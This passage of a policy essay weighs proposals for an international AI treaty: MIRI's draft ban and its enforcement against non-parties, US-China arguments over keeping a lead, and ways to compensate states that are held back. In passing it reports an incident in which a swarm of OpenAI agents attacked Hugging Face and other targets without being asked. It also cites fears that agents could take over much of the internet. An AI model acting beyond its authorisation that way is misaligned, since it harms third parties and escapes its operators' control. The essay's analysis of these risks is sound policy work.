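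Scher and colleagues acknowledge a smaller version of this problem in their own draft. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could have lighter inspections at their sensitive sites, which parties might see as unfair. The states with the most secret computing power would benefit most from this exception.

### States that refuse to join

MIRI argues that a coalition seeking a universal ban can't ignore states that never agreed to it. Researchers could move there, companies could send forbidden work there, and firms bound by the ban would lobby their governments to leave if foreign rivals undercut them. Under the draft, non-parties therefore normally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need authorisation to buy other chips made with processes of 28 nanometres or finer, which include ordinary phone processors. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services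 from these states.

If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any party could take "Protective Actions" against it, meaning cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the council would review it. Parties would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. Non-parties would not have agreed to this, and international law generally doesn't let a treaty impose obligations on a state without its consent. For action against them, Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it allows force before one. Bombing a data centre to prevent the development of superintelligence would require a very broad reading of the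 article.

One reply is that even a country that never planned to train a frontier model would have good reasons to join. Members could keep using existing AI and buy AI chips, with purchases approved by default. MIRI also proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, giving poorer members technical help, and covering a share of their monitoring costs. However, the draft's articles do not require anyone to provide the clusters or the help, so a poor country would be relying on goodwill. Its consent would also not be fully free if refusing meant losing its supply of chips.

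The better reply is that no state has a right to endanger everyone else, so the others may stop it whether or not it consented to the treaty. Residents of a block of flats may likewise stop a neighbour from storing dynamite in his kitchen, even if he never signed the house rules. This argument seems right, though limited. If a government were about to switch on a machine with a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, the fact that it had not ratified a treaty would be a weak objection to stopping it.

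States need good reason to think a non-party's AI project is dangerous before they act against it. The draft treaty, however, would presume that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If a non-party trained a medical model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, the model would pose no plausible threat to human survival, but the presumption could make it a target for sabotage. The proportionality condition ought to prevent this, though each party would apply it before anyone reviewed its judgement. A total ban on chip sales would likewise harm countries that have no dangerous project.

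The principle also counts against the states that would enforce it. If no state may endanger the others, Nigeria and Brazil already have a complaint against the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. That supports making those two countries stop their frontier development, but not letting them judge other states.

MIRI's researchers cite efforts against nuclear proliferation as precedent. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and many governments imposed heavy sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon. These cases show that powerful states will use force and sanctions against proliferation, but not that these measures work reliably. North Korea kept its weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built their own. Scher and colleagues concede that a precedent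 shows only that governments can adopt a measure. A single failure would also matter much more for superintelligence than it has for nuclear weapons.

MIRI's claims about how much coercion the ban needs are in some tension. MIRI warns that one reckless project anywhere could undo everyone's sacrifice, but also argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", since a coalition that controlled the chip supply could keep outsiders from training frontier models. If the second claim is right, control over new chips would be enough to restrain most non-parties, and the coalition would need the threat of force only against the few that already had large stocks of chips. Writing that limit into the treaty would make it easier to justify to everyone else.

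### If catastrophe is unlikely

This argument depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. If it is likely, the frozen positions and the two-member council look like tolerable flaws in a treaty that keeps people alive, but if it is very unlikely, they look like a way for two governments to control a useful technology.

By a rough calculation, whether a treaty would save lives overall depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If unrestricted AI would improve medicine enough to prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, it would save 600,000 lives annually. A treaty that removed the whole danger but also blocked those improvements would have to last more than 1,300 years before it allowed more deaths than it prevented. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, it would take about 13 years. (The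 1% is invented, and the calculation ignores future generations, whose lives would greatly strengthen the case for the treaty.) On these assumptions, if MIRI's halt lasted decades, it would save lives overall if the chance of catastrophe were 10%, but not if it were 0.1%.

Some governments clearly don't put the risk from AI anywhere near one in ten. Trump told the APEC summit in November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", VOA reported. A president who believes that won't see a common prohibition as protection for his citizens, whatever it requires of other states.

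Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also slow mass unemployment, make it harder for terrorists to develop biological weapons with AI, and reduce the risk that one country's sudden advantage provokes a war. People can take these dangers seriously without believing that AI could cause extinction, but most of these dangers don't require the same treaty. A country can respond to unemployment with its own taxes and benefits. There is still a good case for common rules on testing and securing dangerous models, because a model stolen from a careless laboratory could be misused to harm people anywhere.

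A government that thought catastrophe unlikely would have reason to drop the harshest provisions of MIRI's draft and keep some of the others. It would first drop the permission to attack non-parties, because force has to be proportionate to the threat. The ban on research and the cap at a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute would soon become hard to defend too. The government might keep the register of large chip clusters, which burdens owners relatively little and would let governments impose a cap quickly if the evidence of danger grew.

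## The view that the leading state should keep its lead

The United States leads in frontier AI, so it would give up more than other countries under almost any limit. Some Americans conclude that it should refuse all limits. Others want AI development to slow down, provided that democracies stay ahead of China. Both groups believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they disagree about how dangerous AI itself is.

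### Refusing limits

On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, Trump said the United States was leading China "and frankly I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Within days he also called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

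Trump's argument holds only if the United States is ahead, being ahead decides everything, and the warnings are overblown. The second claim is the hardest to make precise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances. If "winning" means having the best model for a few months, it's unclear why the winner would get everything.

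Others who oppose limits emphasise the benefits of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law to ban superintelligence in the United States. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the idea "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable AI could speed up medical discoveries and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026). Losing these benefits would be an absolute loss, which people in any country would suffer under a ban. It gives the United States in particular no reason to stay ahead, since an American patient benefits from a new drug even if a Chinese laboratory finds it first.

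*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sums up the competitive objection in its title. The worry is fair if a slowdown binds only American companies. But a treaty would bind Chinese companies too, so it would favor China only if China cheated or the terms let it catch up.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up AI progress since the summer of 2026. The other is an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argues that an extra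 year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

He proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, and Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China. The first is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause.

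Amodei does not want China to use the slowdown to overtake the United States. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He would also protect American models from theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Under this plan, companies can use the time that the American lead gives them to work on safety. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view, from a second essay published on 30 November, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the same essay, he asked Congress to impose a waiting period of 60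 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successor. If each waiting period delayed American progress by its full length, two or three of them would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models, but the lead clearly leaves little time for safety work.

Amodei still rejects the halt that MIRI wants, at least for now, even though he takes the danger far more seriously than Trump does. In the second essay, he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and adds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

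Amodei also has a financial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies have used the Chinese threat to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about falling behind Chinese competitors. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to want independent evidence of what the lead is worth.

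A company's lead is also different from its country's. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. The delay may set Anthropic back considerably, but it has little effect on the United States' position as long as other American laboratories continue their work.

### What a government owes its own citizens

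The moral case for keeping a lead starts from the idea that a government answers first to its own citizens. They pay its taxes and obey its laws, and they have no other government to protect them. A lead in AI helps protect them from attack and from threats by a rival. A treaty that removed the American lead would therefore expose Americans to a new danger for a benefit that everyone in the world would share.

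A government may reasonably favour its own citizens, within limits. A lawyer owes more to her client than to the other side, but she may not bribe the judge to help him. Similarly, a government may spend more on its own hospitals than on foreign ones, but it has no right to endanger foreigners. If the race to build frontier AI might kill people everywhere, Nigerians bear that risk too, even though the American lead was never meant to protect them.

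Even a government that cared only about Americans would have to consider that a lead might deter a Chinese attack but wouldn't protect them from an American system that its developers can't control. Mark Beall recognised this in testimony to a US House committee (Beall, 2025). He wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but he also said that nobody could win a race to superintelligence and that countries could only survive it. He was open to a narrow deal with China if the two sides could verify it.

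A government's duty to its own citizens can't by itself settle whether to sign a treaty, because the answer also depends on the size of the risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a treaty Americans face a 10% chance of losing control of AI, which would kill everyone, and a 5% chance of Chinese domination. A treaty would cut the first risk to 2% but raise the second to 15%, because China might cheat. It would remove 8 percentage points of one risk and add 10 of the other, so a government that cared only about its own citizens should sign unless it thought Chinese domination at least 80% as bad as everyone dying. If the treaty instead cut the chance of losing control from 1% to 0.2%, and the risks of domination were unchanged, the same government should refuse unless it thought domination less than 8% as bad as everyone dying.

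The complaint that Americans would bear a risk others do not is even weaker, because Chinese citizens already live with a rival's lead. If the United States may refuse any treaty that ends its lead, China may presumably refuse any treaty that preserves it. Both governments would then keep racing, putting their citizens at greater risk of an accident.

Amodei avoids this symmetry by basing his argument on the leading state's form of government. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead." Amodei warned in January 2026 that AI could make possible a "global totalitarian dictatorship" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human*). This is a better argument than national loyalty because a Nigerian could accept it too. A democratic lead would also protect her if the danger is real and the leader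 stays democratic.

Neither condition is certain. A state can oppress its own people without intending to rule anyone else's, and Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei concedes that democracies could turn the same tools on their own citizens. The Toda Peace Institute says the people exposed to the danger should help write the rules, and most of them live outside the leading democracies. A Nigerian, for example, might well prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership but still object to having no say in either.

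### Cheating and lost ground

The strategic argument is that the United States would obey a treaty and China might not. ChinaTalk's rough estimate is that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips. If China hid 5% of them, the equivalent of 140,000 H100s, it could use them to train a model with 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, 14 times as much as a cap of 10²⁵ would allow. However, the United States has about seven times as many chips and could hide roughly a million by concealing the same percentage, so China has at least as much reason to fear cheating.

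Recursive self-improvement would be harder to verify than the number of chips. Amodei's model for a speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the Cold War, but as The New Indian Express points out, those talks capped missiles, which satellites could count. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to let them in. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

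How much the United States would give up under a treaty depends on the size of its lead, and estimates of that lead vary widely. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Brookings researchers put China's best models "several months or more" behind. In 2026, Stanford researchers found that China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The estimates partly measure different things, since a country can have far more chips and only slightly better models. If the Stanford researchers are right, the United States would give up little under a treaty that ended its lead in models, but it would also have little time to respond if China cheated.

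Astral Codex Ten mainly argues that safety rules would slow the leader too little to make it lose the race. That seems right for testing and reporting requirements, which a company with ten times the computing power of its rivals can easily afford. The argument does not apply to a low compute cap, which would stop the leader from using most of that advantage to train bigger models.

Amodei has also argued that a lead makes restraint easier, because a country that is comfortably ahead has room to slow down. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two countries were neck and neck, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep advancing the technology, unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

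But the follower may then speed up. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which includes the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. In one of its four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The newspaper argues that Amodei's essay assumes this outcome. It says the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. A simple model can't predict what Beijing will do, but this one does show a gap in Amodei's plan, which is that export controls can slow China down without making it want to stop.

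### The reply from China

Global Times, a newspaper backed by the Chinese state, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. According to The Standard, the newspaper accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" so that Washington could keep its dominance and exclude China from AI governance. The editorial is not government policy, but China's ministries made a similar complaint in November about the American restrictions on remote access to chips. China's proposals stress an equal right to develop AI.

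When an American proposes safety measures alongside tighter chip controls, Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether the real aim is safety or slowing China down. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers worried about the misuse of AI in general in 2021 and 2022, but then came to focus on China. They supported American companies while trying to slow China's progress, most visibly through the export controls of October 2022.

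The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. This is more persuasive than the accusation about motives. A Chinese laboratory that never learns why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face may train agents that do the same. By The New Indian Express's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. But the argument only supports sharing what laboratories learn from accidents, and doesn't show that the United States should sell China more chips.

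In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He suggests that negotiators start with what both sides could lose. This might help, but the disagreement is about more than tone. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place.

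### A limit that keeps the ranking

An equal percentage cut would preserve the ratio between American and Chinese computing power, but a limit on the speed of AI progress might suit the leader better. It lets both states keep advancing with the leader ahead, whereas a fixed cap eventually lets the follower catch up.

Suppose China is six months behind the United States in AI development and both countries agree to halve their speed. If China secretly returned to full speed while the United States kept to the limit, China would need a year to catch up, so inspectors would have a year to notice. Under a fixed cap that both countries had already reached, secret progress would put the cheater ahead at once. Protection against cheating is therefore a respectable reason for the leader to want to keep its lead.

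China, as the follower, would have no lead to protect it if the United States cheated, and the United States would pull further ahead from the first day. China could fairly ask for stricter inspection of American sites in return for accepting second place. It might also ask for the rule to cover either every method of catching up or none, since a speed limit combined with export controls would slow China in two ways.

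Amodei could probably accept a limit of this kind, since he thinks the United States can keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Trump is less likely to accept one, because if the warnings are exaggerated and the winner takes everything, even a perfectly proportional limit only delays the leading state's victory.

China's reasons to sign would depend on what it expected to happen without a treaty. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. If AI systems also speed up AI research, the country with the best systems may pull further ahead every year. A Chinese government that expected this would gain from fixing the ratio, while one that believed the Stanford finding would expect to catch up soon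 and so would lose from it. The incentives are reversed for American leaders, so the two governments are most likely to agree on a ratio if each is pessimistic about its own prospects.

A time limit on the leading state's advantage could make second place easier to accept. Japan agreed to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain and the United States in 1922, and announced its withdrawal in 1934. An AI treaty could set a date for revising the ratio between the American and Chinese limits, so that China would not have to leave to improve its position. But a known date would encourage both countries to stockpile chips before the limits changed, unless the treaty capped stockpiles too.

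## The view that states held back should be compensated

Most states have no frontier AI laboratory, so they would gain little from a bargain over the ratio between American and Chinese limits. Some advocates for these states argue that a treaty that stops them from catching up should give them lighter duties or a share of AI's benefits. Diplomats call duties that differ by group of states "differentiated obligations". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits.

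### What a latecomer loses

The case for compensation starts with who is responsible for the danger from AI. Nearly all frontier training has taken place in the United States and China, so Kenya, for example, did almost nothing to create that danger. If a treaty then held every country at its current level of AI development, Kenya would stay behind because of a risk that richer countries took.

It's harder to show that Kenya would lose a real opportunity, since most states had little chance of catching up anyway. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. But a low cap would make it much cheaper to train the most capable model allowed. The compute for GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run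 of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would cost about $4 million, which many universities could afford.

Whether a treaty holds latecomers back depends on terms such as the exemption for existing models and the controls on chip sales in MIRI's draft. The treaty itself would cause any loss from such terms, so it seems fair to ask for compensation.

Compensating states for lost opportunities would send most of the money to fairly rich countries, such as France and South Korea, that might plausibly have built frontier models. Malawi needs more help but almost certainly would not have built one. If payments were based on need, they would go to countries like Malawi, but they would then be closer to aid than to compensation, and Malawi would have had a claim to them without any treaty.

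Some poor countries might even gain from slower AI development. Dennis and colleagues note that AI which replaces workers could erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive industries. A call-centre worker in Manila may therefore benefit from a cap. But delaying a good medical model would hurt a village without a doctor more than a city with several hospitals. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so any estimate of a poor country's losses from the treaty will be a rough guess.

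Leading states may also share benefits for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, "technological self-determination" (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs), and geopolitics. The geopolitical motive probably matters most for a treaty, because the leaders could offer benefits in return for signatures. But what they offered each country would depend on how much its signature was worth to them. South Korea could ask for a great deal because of its memory-chip industry, while Malawi could ask for very little.

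### What China and the middle powers propose

Among the leading AI states, China has most openly advocated for countries without frontier AI. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good" and encourages leading countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. The plan proposes neither a limit on AI development nor compensation for one. It also calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that controlled chip sales.

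On the day the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish it in Shanghai, under the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" (China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Xi called the organisation a response to the Global South (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

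Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon were among the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Five more countries, including Vietnam and Togo, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). India is not on the list of founders in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, though this is an article on the popular website Supercar Blondie, not an official record. Membership suggests that these governments want help with AI and a say in its rules, but it is unclear whether any of them would accept a cap on AI development in return.

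The help offered so far is modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If the other 28 founders divided these equally, each would get about 36 a year. China's ministries have since issued a plan that covers access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

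China would be in an awkward position if a treaty included compensation. It has the second-largest stock of AI chips, so under the responsibility standard it should pay, even though it presents itself as the champion of the states that would receive the money. Negotiators could ask it to contribute to a fund for poorer countries while giving it easier terms than the United States.

In their middle-power proposal, Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without frontier AI must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". The group includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Nicolas Miailhe and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. They argue that buying American or Chinese models makes a state dependent on a seller who can copy its data or restrict its service, but avoiding those models leaves it behind. They propose a joint project to build its own frontier models,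 similar to Miailhe's "CERN for AI". On this view, free access to someone else's model is poor compensation, because the recipient is just as dependent as a paying customer.

### Seven forms of compensation

Negotiators could compensate a state in several ways, and some are much easier to take back than others.

| Instrument | Who pays | What the recipient gets | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
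| Later deadlines | Everyone, if the delay adds risk | Time before a rule applies | Only by changing or leaving the treaty |
| Fund | Taxpayers in leading states | Money | Future payments only |
| Access to models | Developers, or governments that subsidise them | Use of models it could not train | Yes, within a day |
| Shared computing power | Chip owners or donors | Chips, or time on them | Rented time, but not delivered chips |
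| Revenue sharing | AI companies' shareholders | Part of the profits | Future payments only |
| Joint laboratory | Member states | Part-ownership of models | The host state could seize it |
| Votes | Leading states, in lost control | A say over limits and benefits | Only by changing or leaving the treaty |

**Later deadlines** have a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries extra time to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In an AI treaty, postponing the compute cap for some states would attract foreign training runs, just as an exemption would, but postponing the rules for small clusters would be safer. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unregistered, and a cluster of that size would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A poor country could take an extra year to register a slightly larger cluster with little danger, provided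 that nobody linked several such clusters together.

**A fund** would let recipients buy what they most need, which may have nothing to do with AI. Its main weakness is that donors often don't pay. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Donors and recipients would also argue about who should spend the money. A recipient government may waste it, but if foreigners bypass the government and pay citizens directly, they make a choice that belongs to the country.

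**Revenue sharing** ties compensation to AI companies' profits. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Under another, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Both fit badly with a treaty that limits AI. A strict cap would make enormous profits less likely, so payments would shrink just when the treaty held the recipients back most.

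A levy on investment has the same problem, though it would start raising money sooner. A 1% levy on the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 would raise $6.5 billion, or about $9 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. If a cap caused the companies to halve their spending, the levy would raise half as much. A fixed sum written into the treaty would be more reliable, if legislatures approved the money.

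**Access to models** could mean free accounts, lower prices or a right to use models through the developer's servers. Price is an obstacle. At the start of 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of the average person's income in a low-income country. Developers could charge less there, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. But lower prices don't help people who are offline, and in 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with digital infrastructure, which carries little risk and would be useful even if AI proved disappointing.

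Developers also give away many models already, so a promise of access may add little. The promise would add more under MIRI's draft, where guaranteeing foreign customers the same terms as domestic ones would help the Brazilian company that started a year too late.

**Shared computing power** would let recipients adapt models to their own languages or train new ones below the cap. They would also need skilled people, who often leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

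Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rewarding states that accept oversight with access to advanced chips. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would share benefits and check compliance, and only states that met its standards could import the chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain over civilian nuclear technology. Chip access would be a strong incentive, but it is doubtful as compensation because many of these states can already buy the chips. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict a technology that trade would have spread anyway, then present relief from the restriction as a benefit. A fair test is whether the recipient is better off than it would have been with no treaty and no new restriction.

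**A joint laboratory** would address the complaint about dependency, since its members would own the models. If ten countries split the cost of the leading cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, each would pay about $2 billion. Canada or South Korea could afford that, but Malawi would need someone else to pay its share. The laboratory might still struggle to keep up. The EU's five planned "gigafactories", with over 100,000 chips each, would together have around a fifth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China already has.

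The laboratory would also conflict with the treaty. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the members could not train a frontier model however much they pooled. They could do so only if the treaty exempted the laboratory, which would then be the most powerful AI developer in the world and perhaps the most dangerous, so everyone would care who ran it. Belfield prefers a partnership led by the United States and its allies, which he thinks would be more legitimate than a purely American project, but China would be unlikely to regard it as compensation.

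**Votes** in the treaty's governing body would cost the leading states no money, but may be the benefit they least want to give. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that the G7 countries belonged to all of seven major international AI governance initiatives, while 118 countries belonged to none. Votes would give those 118 countries some control over how the other benefits were distributed. However, a country that relied on American models or Chinese data centres might vote as its supplier wished.

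### Sharing without spreading the danger

States receiving compensation often want the chips, training methods and powerful models that a treaty would restrict. Money and internet cables don't directly spread dangerous capabilities, and a model that only reads X-rays spreads very little. But a general-purpose model that can help a farmer diagnose a crop disease may also help someone design a pathogen.

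Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting foreigners use it from there. They can then refuse harmful requests and block users who misuse it. Companies that rent out chips could check whether a customer seems to be training a large model. Controls built into the chips might one day do this more reliably, but they need much more research. None of these methods works once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. Safeguards are also in the recipients' interest, since poorer countries have fewer resources to deal with a pandemic or a cyber attack.

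Sharing technology can also lead a state to join the race. Suppose, with invented figures, that winning would be worth 100 to a country and a frontier programme would cost it 8. With a 5% chance of winning, its expected gain is 5, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. If another state shares enough chips and training methods to raise that chance to 15%, the expected profit is 7 and the country enters. Even then, a payment of 10 conditional on staying out would have been enough to deter it. For countries close to the frontier, compensation in money therefore seems safer than compensation in technology. This is a poor reason to withhold computing power from Malawi, which won't enter the race either way.

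### Promises that the provider can break

In June 2026, foreign users abruptly lost access to two American models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were now subject to export controls (Dasgupta, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models that day. The government had acted on national security grounds, according to Gokkoyun (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access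 the next day.

During the interruption, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 would have had to wait for the US government to make a decision in which Kenya had no part, and the only organisations to get a model back early were American. However, the interruption did not break a treaty promise, Americans lost access to the models too, it lasted less than three weeks, and the government may have had good reasons for it. A treaty could make such a cut-off unlawful, although the United States would surely insist on an exception for national security, which is the reason it gave in June.

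A cut-off would also do more harm under a treaty. Today a customer who loses one company's model can usually switch to another's, and a country with its own programme can fall back on that. A country that had closed its programme in return for access would have lost its researchers to other jobs and might need years to rebuild.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, adds that states may doubt they would receive a promised share of future benefits, because the leading state could become too powerful for others to hold it to its promise. That danger is greatest if the treaty only slows development, or lets the leading states continue it in a laboratory of their own. A fixed cap that everyone obeyed would keep the leader from getting so far ahead.

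**Escrow** means that a neutral third party holds what the provider has promised. It works well for money. A leading state could deposit ten years of payments before the recipient closed its programme, and the holder would release them on schedule. For access, the provider could leave a copy of the model in a data centre in, say, Switzerland, which would serve the recipient if the provider stopped. The copy would stay useful for years under a fixed cap, but newer models would soon overtake it under a speed limit. The Swiss would have to guard it against thieves, withstand American pressure, and judge whether a cut-off was a breach or a genuine safety measure. In June 2026 they would have had to make that judgement within hours.

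Delivering compensation in stages as a country winds down its programme limits how much either side can lose at once. If a country gave up a $10 billion programme in ten equal steps, and received a tenth of the promised benefits after each, it would never be more than $1 billion out of pocket. This suits chips, cash and buildings. It's less helpful for access to models, which the country would need every year, because once it had closed its programme it would have nothing left to withhold if access were cut off.

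**Treaty-bound AI systems** are the most ambitious remedy. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. If such agents managed the delivery of benefits, they would refuse an order to stop it, which could make the commitment almost irrevocable. But in June officials cut off the models without an AI agent, by sending a notice to a company, which complied. A government that wanted to break its promise could do the same, or replace the agents with obedient ones, unless other states could check which agents it used. The proposal might help if AI systems come to run much of a government's work, but it offers little to a state deciding whether to sign in the next few years.

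Published weights are more dependable than any of these, since nobody can recall a model from thousands of computers. A licence may still forbid some uses, as Meta's licence for its Llama models does for most military ones. Nor could anyone recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous. A provider needs an off switch to keep a model safe, but the switch also gives the recipient reason to fear losing access. Publication is the obvious answer for models weak enough to be harmless. For the strongest models, the parties could require both a provider and a group of recipients to approve any use of the switch, except for a short emergency stop.

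The recipient can also protect itself by keeping a small programme that trains models up to the compute cap. The cap doesn't require a country to dismiss its researchers or scrap its chips. Losing access to the provider's models would then hurt less, and the provider would have less to gain by threatening to cut it off. The other parties would have to inspect the programme, because a team that can replace a lost model can also help its government break the cap.

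## The view that interests matter more than fairness

Escrow accounts and staged payments are useful because a government may break a promise when it would gain by doing so. Some economists and game theorists assume the same about every obligation in a treaty. In their view, a state joins a treaty and obeys it when it is better off doing so than staying out or cheating, and an unequal division of the burdens does no harm as long as each state remains better off. They conclude that negotiators should work out how to detect and punish violations before they argue about how to divide the burdens.

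### Agreements that enforce themselves

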